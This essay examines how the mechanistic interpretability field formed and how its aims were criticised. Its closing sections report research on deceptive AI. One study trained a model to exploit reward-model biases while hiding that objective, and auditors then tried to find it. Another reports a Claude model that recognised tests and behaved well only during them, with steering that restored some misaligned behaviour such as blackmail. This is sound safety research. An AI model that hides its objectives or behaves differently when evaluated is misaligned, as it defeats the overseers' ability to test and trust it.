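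The number of such lines is harder to establish. In the same interview, Rob Wiblin said the field had grown from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds, and named Nanda among the few who had done most to bring this about. Nanda put the number at a couple of hundred. But public interest in language models also grew enormously in those years, as did research on nearly every aspect of them. The field's growth fits the view that conviction made it, but it would also fit the view that people wanted to know how language models worked once the models became important.

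Tools also spread the program's habits. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers read and change a language model's activations. He credits Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, as a main inspiration for its interface. Amodei writes that Anthropic also invests in interpretability startups, and he urges competitors to spend more on their own interpretability teams. Such support widens the program's reach, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of that reach came from persuasion and how much from a large company's resources.

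Academia has been less welcoming. Amodei mentions reports that ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejected a very popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on what seemed to be pretexts. He adds that this would be self-defeating "if true". The workshop's popularity is a sign of an established field, but its rejection, if the reports are right, would suggest that some academics still did not accept the field. Supporters can use this to argue that the research needed people who would carry on without academic approval, but unconfirmed reports of one rejection are weak evidence.

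Nanda's testimony may be the most persuasive, because he now regrets part of the influence. He told 80,000 Hours that small groups built the field at a time when many people doubted that studying a model's internals would reveal anything. He thinks this biased the field towards very zoomed-in work that aimed at full understanding, and that it neglected broader approaches because of "founder effects", a term from biology for the lasting influence of the few individuals that start a new population. Amodei also says that Olah's group shaped the field, but this reflects well on his company. Nanda works at a rival laboratory and makes much the same claim as a criticism.

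### Why a science may need stubborn people

None of this shows that conviction was a good thing. A person can shape a field by being wrong, and a careful researcher would normally put effort where the evidence points. But philosophers of science have argued that a community does better if some of its members work on ideas the evidence doesn't favor.

Suppose ten researchers want to solve a problem and can choose between two methods. Method A needs at least five people, and with them it succeeds with probability 0.5. Method B needs at least three, and with them it succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of A. If all ten choose A, the group succeeds with probability 0.5. If seven choose A and three choose B, the group fails only when both methods fail, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it succeeds with probability 0.6.

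But a researcher who wants to have worked on the winning method does better by choosing A, which offers a chance of 0.5, compared with at most 0.2 for B. If all ten are on A and one leaves for B, that person has no chance, because B needs three people. If one of the three on B gives up and switches to A, that person's chance rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but the group's chance falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, analysed this gap between what is best for each scientist and what is best for the community in a 1990 article on the division of cognitive labour. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), he concluded that scientists who want fame may produce more successful science than those who care only about the truth.

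If each successful method earns a prize that the people who worked on it share equally, each of the ten researchers can expect 0.5/10, or 0.05 of a prize, when all of them work on A. In the 7–3 split, each person on A can expect 0.5/7, about 0.071, and each person on B can expect 0.2/3, about 0.067. Moving from B to A would lower a researcher's expected share to 0.5/8, about 0.063, and moving from A to B would lower it to 0.2/4, or 0.05. Nobody gains by moving, so the split holds even though no one is trying to help the group.

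One or two people trying method B can expect to gain nothing from it. Three people would have to switch together, or somebody would have to start before it produced results and stay until others came, which would take conviction. The circuits program can be thought of as method B, an unpopular approach that needed a minimum number of people and had someone who would not leave. But nobody knows the real probabilities, or whether the threshold was three people or thirty. If one person could have made useful progress alone at any time, there was less need for anyone to persist without others.

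The researchers in this example know the odds from the start, but real scientists have to learn them, partly from one another, so misleading evidence can lead most of them to abandon a correct idea. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, studied this problem with a formal model and the history of research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the correct idea that bacteria were to blame. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it only in the 1980s. The earlier researchers had responded sensibly to the evidence, but because they had all relied on the same study, hardly anyone was left to find the mistake.

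Zollman found two ways to stop a scientific community from abandoning an idea too early. One is to limit how much information scientists get from each other, so that a misleading result does not reach everyone at once. The other is to start them with extreme beliefs, so that each needs a lot of evidence to change sides. Either method keeps several ideas alive long enough for a fair test, but using both prevents the community from ever agreeing on the truth. Zollman concluded that a science needs diversity only for a time.

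### How biased learners can reach better answers

Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, asked whether a reasoning error could have the same effect. They studied confirmation bias, the tendency to trust evidence that fits one's beliefs and to resist evidence that doesn't. They added it to a computer simulation in which a group tries to find the better of two slot-machine arms. Arm B pays off with probability 0.5 and arm A with probability 0.499.

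In each round, every member of the group pulls the arm they currently think is better 1,000 times and then reports the result to everyone. Each member keeps a running count of successes α and failures β for each arm and estimates the arm's value as α/(α + β). The counts start at small random values, so members disagree at first about which arm is better. The problem is hard because 1,000 pulls of B produce on average only one more success than 1,000 pulls of A, while luck routinely changes either total by about 15.

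To add the bias, Gabriel and O'Connor let members ignore reports that surprise them. Each member works out the probability λ that the reported result would occur if their present beliefs were right, and accepts the report with probability

p = λᵗ,

where t sets the strength of the bias. At t = 0 everyone accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, a member accepts the report with probability 0.56 at t = 0.25, and with probability 0.32 at t = 0.5. Members always accept their own results.

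Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulated groups for each combination of settings, with t between 0 and 0.75, and found that the more biased groups more often agreed on the better arm. This is because only one of the two possible mistakes is permanent. If everyone comes to prefer A, nobody pulls B, so no new evidence about B arrives. This could happen if B has bad luck in an early run and pays off only 470 times in 1,000. In an unbiased group, everybody takes this result into account, and those who had favoured B may all switch. In a biased group, the members who already think well of B tend to disregard the result and keep pulling B. The bad luck averages out, and their later results slowly convince the rest.

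Bias also makes groups slower to agree. Without it, all the groups agreed within 10,000 rounds. At the strongest setting, Gabriel and O'Connor had to run the simulation for 30,000 rounds before more than 95% of them did. They point out that a group that needs a decent answer soon may do better with less stubbornness, even if it then misses the best answer more often. This matters for interpretability because Amodei describes the research as being in a race with the growing power of AI models, and a method that succeeds too late is of little use for safety.

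They also caution that the simulation shows only that irrational stubbornness can help a group in principle. Whether this carries over to real people is, they write, "another question". Results of this kind can also depend on the numbers chosen for the model. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed this for a related finding of Zollman's, that groups sometimes learn better when their members communicate less. The effect fades when the problem is easy, because most groups then find the right answer anyway. The broader idea that a temporary variety of approaches improves inquiry has held up better across different models.

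Stubbornness is also only one way to get that variety. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* adds others, such as noisy communication and social networks with few connections. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) suggests that funding bodies could coordinate who works on what. Scientists could then follow the evidence while the funder made sure someone was testing the less popular idea. This weakens the case for conviction somewhat. In the models, somebody had to keep working on method B, but a patient funder might have arranged that without anyone believing in B more than the evidence warranted.

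The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that values which push a scientist towards a conclusion chosen in advance can make a group more reliable, even when they damage that scientist's own reasoning. Olah's remark that aesthetics moved him more than optimism fits this argument. Finding a network's internal structure beautiful could keep a researcher working on whether that structure is complete until better evidence came in, even though its beauty is not evidence that it is complete.

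### When stubbornness helps and when it harms

In the models, persistence helps the group only under certain conditions. Other people have to be pursuing the alternatives. The three researchers on method B help because seven remain on A. If six of the ten became devoted to B, only four would remain on A, which needs five, and the group's chance of success would fall to 0.2. The two methods must also be able to fail separately. If B could succeed only when A did, moving three people to it would not raise the group's chance of success above 0.5.

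This condition held for the circuits program around 2020. Most interpretability researchers were working on saliency maps, probes and other methods, so the few who insisted on reading weights diverted very little effort from other approaches. It is less clear that the condition still held by 2025, when Sharkey and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, the most popular way to break up a model's activations without labelled examples.

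Stubborn researchers also have to share their results where others will see them. In the simulation, the members who stick with B rescue the group only because their data eventually reach the people who prefer A. The circuits program made its work easy to check by publishing at length, explaining its methods to beginners and letting outsiders inspect the same neurons. Anthropic's largest models are harder for outsiders to check because only the company's staff can inspect every part of them.

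Finally, beliefs must still give way to strong evidence. In their larger study, Gabriel and O'Connor changed one rule so that members always rejected reports they considered too unlikely, instead of accepting them with a small probability. Some groups then never agreed. Members who preferred A dismissed the data that could have corrected them, and these groups split into permanent camps. The difference between accepting surprising evidence one time in fifty and never accepting it looks slight from outside and may be hard to see in one's own behaviour, but over thousands of rounds it determines whether the group can recover from a mistake.

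The test for a research program is whether its members can name a result that would make them stop, and whether they do stop when it arrives. Olah met part of this standard when he said what worried him most and planned for partial failure. Nanda met more of it when, after spending years on the hope of full understanding he had taken up from Olah's work, he told 80,000 Hours that it had not worked out very well. He still thinks it was right to find out how far the ambitious approach could go.

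## The case that the field would have formed without it

When "Zoom In" appeared in 2020, researchers elsewhere were already labelling neurons, reading information out of hidden layers and changing activations to see how the output changed. These methods make up much of mechanistic interpretability today. So even someone who accepts that Olah's group was persistent and influential can think the field would exist, perhaps under another name, if he had given up in 2016.

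### One name for two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) gives the fullest version of this history and distinguishes four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrowest covers only research that finds the causal steps by which a network turns its input into its output. A broader one covers any study of a model's activations or weights. Some people use the term for whatever a particular community produces, and others use it for all interpretability research.

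Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability for image models. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that his approach was new and important for image models. But by the time the program turned to language models in 2021, language researchers had been publishing analyses of their networks' internal structure since 2016. Their workshop, BlackBoxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences. In 2020 the association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. The circuits thread, a much smaller effort, began that same year.

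Most people who took up mechanistic interpretability of language models came from outside this community, often motivated by a fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. They posted on forums, Discord and Slack, and some argued against formal publication because it might help make AI more capable. Many language researchers did not know they existed. When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, the older community complained that they were rediscovering its results. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, objected that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. That paper was by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others outside Olah's group, so the complaint is better evidence about the wider movement than about the circuits program.

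Nanda's popular guide to the field shows how little the label "mechanistic" had come to depend on method. He classed activation patching, a technique for swapping activations between runs of a model, as mechanistic and credited it to the paper that introduced ROME, a method for editing facts in a model. But he classed ROME itself as not mechanistic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe both published in the older tradition and have some reason to stress that it came first. But they discussed their paper with Olah and Nanda, and they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the same clash and includes the newcomers' reply that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the older community increasingly embraces the label, but *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that academia has not broadly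 adopted it.

### Labelled neurons and probes

One of the parallel lines began in computer vision. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well each neuron in an image network matched a concept that people would recognize. They compared each neuron's activity with labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours in a large collection of pictures.

Bau and colleagues also asked whether single neurons were more meaningful than other directions in a layer's activations. If every direction were equally meaningful, a random mixture of neurons would match a concept as well as a single neuron does. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reported that single neurons were significantly more interpretable than this would predict. So about three years before Olah and colleagues cited their thousands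 of hours of looking at neurons, Bau's group had statistical evidence that many neurons were interpretable, though it did not go on to work out from the weights how one neuron's response arises from others.

Language researchers relied more on probes. From 2016 they used them to look for grammatical properties in a network's hidden layers, and many found that the lower layers held mostly local information, as in vision networks. By 2018 they had also found that some probes appeared to get more information from random vectors than from a trained network's vectors. This was a serious problem because it suggested that the probe itself was learning the task. Researchers responded with better baselines, limits on how complex a probe could be, and experiments that removed a property from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed. When Olah warned in 2023 that a probe can find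 a "dog head detector" where there is none, researchers had already been debating such problems for several years.

Several current methods come from this tradition. Researchers still use linear probes, and the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional guess at the next word from a middle layer, is a kind of probe. Steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes, draws heavily on earlier work on arithmetic with word vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe place Arditi's study of refusal among the papers that use this additive property. His result therefore builds on work independent of the circuits program, as well as on Olah's influence through Nanda.

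### Swapping activations

A probe can show that a network holds some information without showing that the network uses it. David Bau, first author of *Network Dissection*, makes this distinction in Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, where he reduces many questions about networks to what they know and what they use. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it.

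In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Jesse Vig and colleagues borrowed a method from the study of cause and effect that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that does not. They treated neurons and attention heads, mainly in GPT-2, as the intermediate steps and gender bias as the effect.

Suppose a model reads "The nurse said that" and must choose between "he" and "she". Let Y be its preference for "he". If we replace "nurse" with "man", Y rises, and the rise is the total effect. To find one neuron's share, we run the original prompt again but force that neuron to take the value it had when the prompt said "man". In simplified form,

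indirect effect = Y("nurse", with the neuron as for "man") − Y("nurse").

A large value means the neuron carries much of the bias. Vig and colleagues found stronger bias effects in larger models. According to the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), they also found the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

The paper appeared in April 2020, a month after "Zoom In", and took its framework from Judea Pearl's 2001 work. It is very unlikely that one prompted the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it and a 2020 paper by Atticus Geiger and colleagues with the first use of activation patching on neural networks.

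Geiger's line of work became known for causal abstraction, which gives an exact meaning to the claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, and separately on 4, 5 and 6. We then take the activations from the second run that we believe hold the sum of the first two numbers (4 + 5 = 9) and put them into the first run. If we are right, the network should now answer 12, because it adds 3 to 9. If such predictions hold for many inputs, the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the network.

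Meng and colleagues (2022) used a related intervention to locate facts in language models. They corrupted the model's representation of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which brought back the correct answer. Activations in the middle layers were among the most important. Their editing method, ROME, changed the weights in one of these layers so that the model output a different fact.

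Activation patching is now standard in mechanistic interpretability, including research that takes its questions from the circuits program. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tested whether their features affected how a model completes sentences like "Alice gave a snack to". When they copied features from a run with a different name into the original run, the answer moved towards the new name. Shifting the answer took fewer patches with their features than with directions from an older statistical method. They describe activation patching as a form of causal mediation analysis and cite Vig.

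The circuits group also intervened on networks early on, for example by removing the detectors for right-facing animals. But the general method most researchers now use to test a circuit came from outside the program and would almost certainly have existed without it.

### Who first took features apart

Sparse autoencoders are the hardest case for the argument that the field would have formed without the circuits program, because many people regard them as the program's main achievement. But the idea behind them well predates the program's work on language.

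Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. They asked what happens to a word with several meanings, such as "tie". They argued that its vector is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its separate meanings would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(clothing) + α₂v(drawn match) + …

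In their theory, each weight is the share of the word's uses that have that meaning. If a text used the word with only these two meanings, and the first was three times as common as the second, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25.

To test this, they replaced pairs of unrelated words with invented words, one per pair, throughout a large text and trained vectors for the invented words. These vectors pointed in nearly the predicted directions, with a similarity of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. With 30,000 pairs, or about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity stayed above 0.7.

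Arora and colleagues then used sparse coding, a method also used in neuroscience and image processing, to find the meanings automatically. It produced about 2,000 directions, far more than the vectors' 300 dimensions, and approximated each word as a sum of at most five of them. For "tie", it found directions for clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches and wiring, and one for opera singers, which looks like a mistake. They wrote that the meanings lie in "linear superposition". By 2018, researchers had also applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors, as in *xSense*.

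Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, but a transformer computes a new vector for each word at every layer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, extended the method to these vectors by learning a single dictionary of directions for all 12 layers of the language model BERT. One direction came to represent "left" as a verb, as in "he left the party". In the lowest layer it responded to every use of "left", but by the fourth layer it separated the verb from the other uses about as well as a version of BERT trained on labelled examples.

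Yun and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues but nothing from the circuits program, and their co-author Bruno Olshausen had helped develop sparse coding in neuroscience in the 1990s. They argued that a new method was needed because probes can confirm only the structure a researcher already expects, and because the individual dimensions of a transformer's vectors have no clear meaning. Olah gave much the same reasons for working from the bottom up. This is the best evidence that other people would have reached the program's ideas by themselves.

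Accounts differ on the dictionary's size. Yun and colleagues write that such a dictionary typically has more directions than the vectors have dimensions, but *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), describes the one Yun and colleagues used as having fewer. If Anthropic is right, Yun and colleagues had the method but had not used it to look for more features than dimensions, which the superposition hypothesis predicts.

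The later work did not arise independently. In September 2022, Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which showed that small networks can learn to overlap their features and suggested dictionary learning as one way to separate them. Later that year Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried a sparse autoencoder on artificial data with twice as many features as dimensions. To their slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered the original features. Their report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, opens by attributing the search for such a method to Anthropic's results. Cunningham and colleagues then built on that report. They noted that their approach resembled that of Yun and colleagues, and took from Anthropic the hope that a complete list of features could rule out dangerous behaviour.

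Bricken and colleagues also say that *Toy Models* prompted the other groups' work. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the other groups' own papers support it. The work by Conjecture and Cunningham is therefore not evidence that the field would have found the problem without the program.

Researchers outside Anthropic do deserve credit for the solution. Anthropic was exploring several approaches at once and spent much of its effort trying to train models without superposition, which failed. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that it was Sharkey's group that focused on dictionary learning, especially sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues also published first, in September 2023, a few weeks before Anthropic. The circuits program gave researchers a reason to look for a solution, but outsiders did much to choose the method, which was already several years old.

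### The reply that nobody else wanted the whole network

Supporters of the program can accept these dates and reply that the other researchers had different goals. Bau and colleagues measured whether neurons matched concepts, Vig and colleagues looked for the source of one bias, and Arora and colleagues wanted to separate the meanings of words. None of them set out to reverse engineer a network completely. On this view, that aim was the program's contribution, and the others had only some of the tools for it.

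The reply has some force, as Yun and colleagues' own results show. In the upper layers of BERT, they found a direction that responded to repeated text, such as a line that appears twice in a song, whatever the words were. They called this a "repetitive pattern detector" and left how attention might produce it to future research. About a year later, Anthropic described induction heads, which also deal with repeated text. The two findings concern different models and may not involve the same mechanism. But Yun and colleagues described only what the direction responded to, while the circuits group also explained how pairs of attention heads worked together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that this went beyond earlier studies, which had described attention heads one at a time.

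Still, researchers outside Olah's group also demanded complete explanations. Some researchers in causal abstraction want to reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that follow a computation from input to output. Induction heads do not meet this standard because they cover only one step. A full account would also have to explain how the model recognizes a repeating pattern and how it turns the copied information into a prediction. So people outside the program now ask for a fuller explanation of a single behaviour than the program delivered, but they have not generally asked for an account of everything a network does.

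The reply is also weaker than it seems, because most researchers in the field do not aim for complete reverse engineering either. Saphra and Wiegreffe find that many recent papers use "mechanistic" for any inspection of a model's internals. If the program's distinctive contribution was the goal of complete reverse engineering, much of the research now called mechanistic would fit into the older tradition.

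### How much depended on the program

Probes, activation patching, fact editing and steering would very probably exist today without the circuits program. They originated separately, and most answer questions that anyone working with language models would eventually ask. Causal abstraction would probably exist too, since it grew out of formal work on causation. The observation that networks mix several meanings in one vector had appeared by 2016 and would have been hard to miss for long, because individual dimensions in transformers are so difficult to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues found them no easier to interpret than random directions.

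It is less clear that anyone would have made this mixing the field's central problem. Yun and colleagues had a working method in March 2021, but two and a half years later Cunningham and colleagues found few earlier dictionaries of this kind for pretrained models, and named only Yun's and Conjecture's. After Anthropic published its results in October 2023, Saphra and Wiegreffe report a flurry of papers on sparse autoencoders. Public interest in language models had grown sharply in the meantime, and some of those papers would have appeared anyway. But the delay suggests that a good method can go almost unused until a well-known group gives people a reason to care about it.

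The practice of reading an algorithm from a network's weights probably depended on the program more than any other part of the field did. Neither the vision researchers who labelled neurons nor the language researchers who trained probes had made it their main work. The program also gave people who worried about AI a reason to study networks from the inside. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities concerned with catastrophic risk have since given millions of dollars to such research. Those charities might still have become interested in interpretability through someone else.

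Without Olah's group, the field would most likely have grown out of BlackBoxNLP and the causal methods of 2020. Researchers would have tested particular claims about particular behaviours, and the field would have had closer ties to linguistics and fewer people from AI safety. They might well have reached sparse dictionaries a few years later, as one technique among several. They would still have studied the internals of language models, but probably few would have tried to account for everything they found there.

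## The case that conviction gave the field the wrong aim

Olah's group probably influenced the field most through its hope of accounting for everything inside a network. Several critics think this hope was misguided. In their view, Olah's persistence persuaded others to follow him, and many capable people then spent years on a goal they could not reach or did not need.

The complaint that complete understanding is impossible is separate from the complaint that it is unnecessary, although the two often appear in the same essay. Someone can believe that complete understanding is impossible and regret it, because they think nothing else would make advanced AI safe, while someone else can believe that it is possible but that methods that take less work are enough. Evidence for one complaint therefore often doesn't support the other.

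### Small tasks and chosen examples

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, wrote one of the most detailed early criticisms in his blog series, the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He judged interpretability as an engineer would, by whether its tools help anyone find or fix a fault in a real system. Daniel Filan, who had doubted that inspecting neurons by hand would scale, interviewed him about the series on the podcast AXRP (2023).

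Casper first objected to hand-picked examples. Olah and colleagues opened a 2017 article on feature visualization with images that are easy to describe. When Casper looked up random neurons from a deep layer of another vision network on OpenAI's Microscope site, he found much murkier images. He admitted to putting the best example first in his own papers, but he worried about arguments that consist of such examples and don't account for how many candidates the researchers looked through. A large network contains so many groups of neurons that some will resemble a meaningful circuit by chance. He also cited an experiment by Borowski and colleagues in which people predicted a neuron's responses better from ordinary photographs than from feature visualizations.

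This is a fair criticism of much of "Zoom In", which presented selected circuits. It is less fair to the work on curve detectors, which the group tested in several ways and rebuilt by hand. Casper himself wrote that this work and Nanda's on modular addition left little room for plausible doubt. So the examples are real, but it is still unclear how much they reveal about the rest of a network.

His second objection was that researchers studied toy tasks. In 2022 Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. By their account, a circuit in the model collects the names, drops any that occur twice, and outputs the one left, Mary. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates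 to someone. Dropping the repeated names leaves Alice, but GPT-2 small correctly answered Charlie. The circuit therefore explains the model's answers on one family of sentences but not its wider ability.

Casper added that people can easily guess the mechanism behind tasks such as modular addition, but could not easily do so for any problem hard enough to need a neural network. He was partly wrong about this, since Nanda had not guessed his model's method in advance. But modular addition poses no danger, and Casper could reasonably ask why papers motivated by safety so seldom explained their choice of task.

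He was also struck by how much expert labour each explanation took. He concluded that automating the search for explanations was the only mechanistic work that safety researchers should prioritize. One reader thought this too strict, because it would be enough if the human labour grew much more slowly than the networks.

Casper asked readers to imagine hearing that circuits researchers had removed the neurons behind a model's biases, or found hundreds of understandable ways to fool a classifier. He expected them to be amazed, although researchers using other methods had already done similar things. He thought the field was judging its own work by an easier standard, and he wanted benchmarks that compared all methods on the same tasks. In May 2024 he wrote down ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. The paper fell short of them. In *EIS XIII* (2024) he began to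 worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did, though one disappointing paper is weak evidence about a company's motives.

Most of this evidence shows slow progress, which could mean that the goal was bad or only that the research was young. Casper said that exploratory work should continue but should not take up most of the effort. He was more critical of the program's most ambitious hope, that researchers could one day verify that a model will never do a certain thing. Input changes too small for a person to notice regularly cause networks to misbehave, so he thought interpretability was unlikely to make much progress toward such guarantees.

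### Whether something else would work better

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through an existing list of ways interpretability might reduce AI risk and asked whether each had a better alternative. For example, he argued that someone who wants to predict what future systems will be able to do can learn more from recent conference papers than from a model's neurons. He thought the field's main motive was to audit models for deception, which he called out of reach. He also thought too many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability.

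Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine in advance. The history of the program gives his reply some support. Segerie's test would probably have ended the program in its first years, when other methods were better at most of what it could do. But the same reply could protect any research from criticism, so it needs some independent sign that a breakthrough is coming.

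Segerie had warned readers that he erred towards claims that were too strong, and he later reviewed them one by one. He admitted that he had been too confident about sparse autoencoders, which had worked better than he expected. He now thought "out of reach" was slightly too strong, though he pointed out that the first important demonstrations of deceptive AI had come from observing how models behave. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task. He also said he scheduled interpretability early in his course because it draws students in. If the subject attracts people so easily, its popularity is poor evidence of its value.

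### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to hide. Anthropic published the work in March 2025 as a joint project of its alignment and interpretability teams, and Olah was a co-author.

The secret concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model can have odd biases, such as giving recipes a higher score whenever they mention chocolate. Marks and colleagues wanted a language model that would exploit any such bias and not admit it.

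*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* trained a model to have a hidden objective, according to a reader's notes on the paper. The model first trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, then on examples that exploited 47 of them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for exploiting those 47 and penalized it for admitting its objective. The finished model also exploited the five biases held out as a test, and new ones described to it in a prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits.

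Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained, and three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of its training data. In a second, unblinded study, the researchers compared eight techniques. Nanda called such games one of the best ways so far to test how useful different techniques are.

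The experiment closely resembles the auditing game that Olah's team at OpenAI had played with image classifiers. The program therefore had a practical test of its tools from early on, though most of its papers did not use it. This weakens the charge that the program was too ambitious to include such tests, but it also makes their rarity harder to excuse.

It is unclear how much interpretability contributed to the success. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind praised the experiment but noted that the data given to the auditors included some obviously suspicious training documents. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a model that had acquired a hidden goal by accident.

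A later and larger test supports that caution. AI agents audited 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, using 13 different sets of tools. They succeeded most often with tools that only let them question a model from outside. Interpretability tools helped with models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, as the 2025 model had, but not with models trained in another way or trained harder to conceal it. Even when a tool pointed to the right answer, an agent could fail to make good use of it. Together, the two tests suggest that Segerie was wrong to say such audits were out of reach but may have been right that easier methods would often work as well.

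### Systems that may not come apart

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, went further than Casper or Segerie and blamed poor results on a mistaken idea of what a neural network is. They consider it a complex system, one with so many weakly connected parts that its important properties appear only in the whole. Meteorologists do not predict the weather by following every molecule. A driver often cannot explain choosing one parking space over the next, because many small influences produced the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect an AI's decisions to be similar.

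Critics also argue that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a vastly smaller program could probably replace the model. A short explanation must therefore leave out the unusual cases, where risks often arise.

This is a good argument against one-paragraph explanations, which the program did not promise. Olah compared the task to reverse engineering the Linux kernel, which is also too large to hold in one's head. Programmers understand it by looking up the part they need. A reader of a later defence of ambitious interpretability anticipated this answer and argued that it was inadequate, because being certain about one part of a model requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere changes the answer, which again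 means dealing with all the detail. The objection seems right about certainty, but it has less force against answers that are only very likely to be correct.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down instead, through representation engineering. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons that accompany a quality such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Hendrycks helped develop the method, so he has a stake in the argument, as Olah does. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases also counts against their own proposal, since a pattern learned from typical examples of honesty may fail on the unusual inputs where a model deceives someone.

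The critics' evidence is a list of methods that excited researchers and then disappointed them. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear type of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months studying the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of components that seemed to handle one task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Both cases are relevant, but the list also includes saliency maps, which are irrelevant because Olah's group defined its approach partly in opposition to them.

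Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns on interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Chris Potts of Stanford, offers counterexamples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image networks to find a better classifier. More recently, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Olah said in 2021 that he knew of no compelling case in which interpretability had improved a model, so he either set a higher standard than Potts or overlooked the 2013 result. The improvements Potts cites made models more capable, but not necessarily safer.

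### DeepMind's change of course

Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote that DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability. The DeepMind team itself said it was cutting back research on sparse autoencoders. Nanda and his colleagues made the broader change public that December, when they said that over the past year they had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering for what they called pragmatic interpretability. Tan (2024) had announced a similar decision a year earlier in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*.

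Under the new approach, a researcher starts with a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) go well. The researcher then chooses a "proxy task", a test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

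That example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail, the rate had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and took the difference:

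v = a(test) − a(real user).

Nanda's team then subtracted a multiple of v from the model's activations during the tests, so that the model was less likely to identify them as tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team noted that v might also have partly represented misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could itself have caused the misaligned behaviour, but they did not think this had happened.

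Nanda (2025) said in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the old aim of near-complete understanding had been useless in this case, while a crude subtraction had worked. His team would have expected sparse autoencoders to help, but they had done no better than the subtraction.

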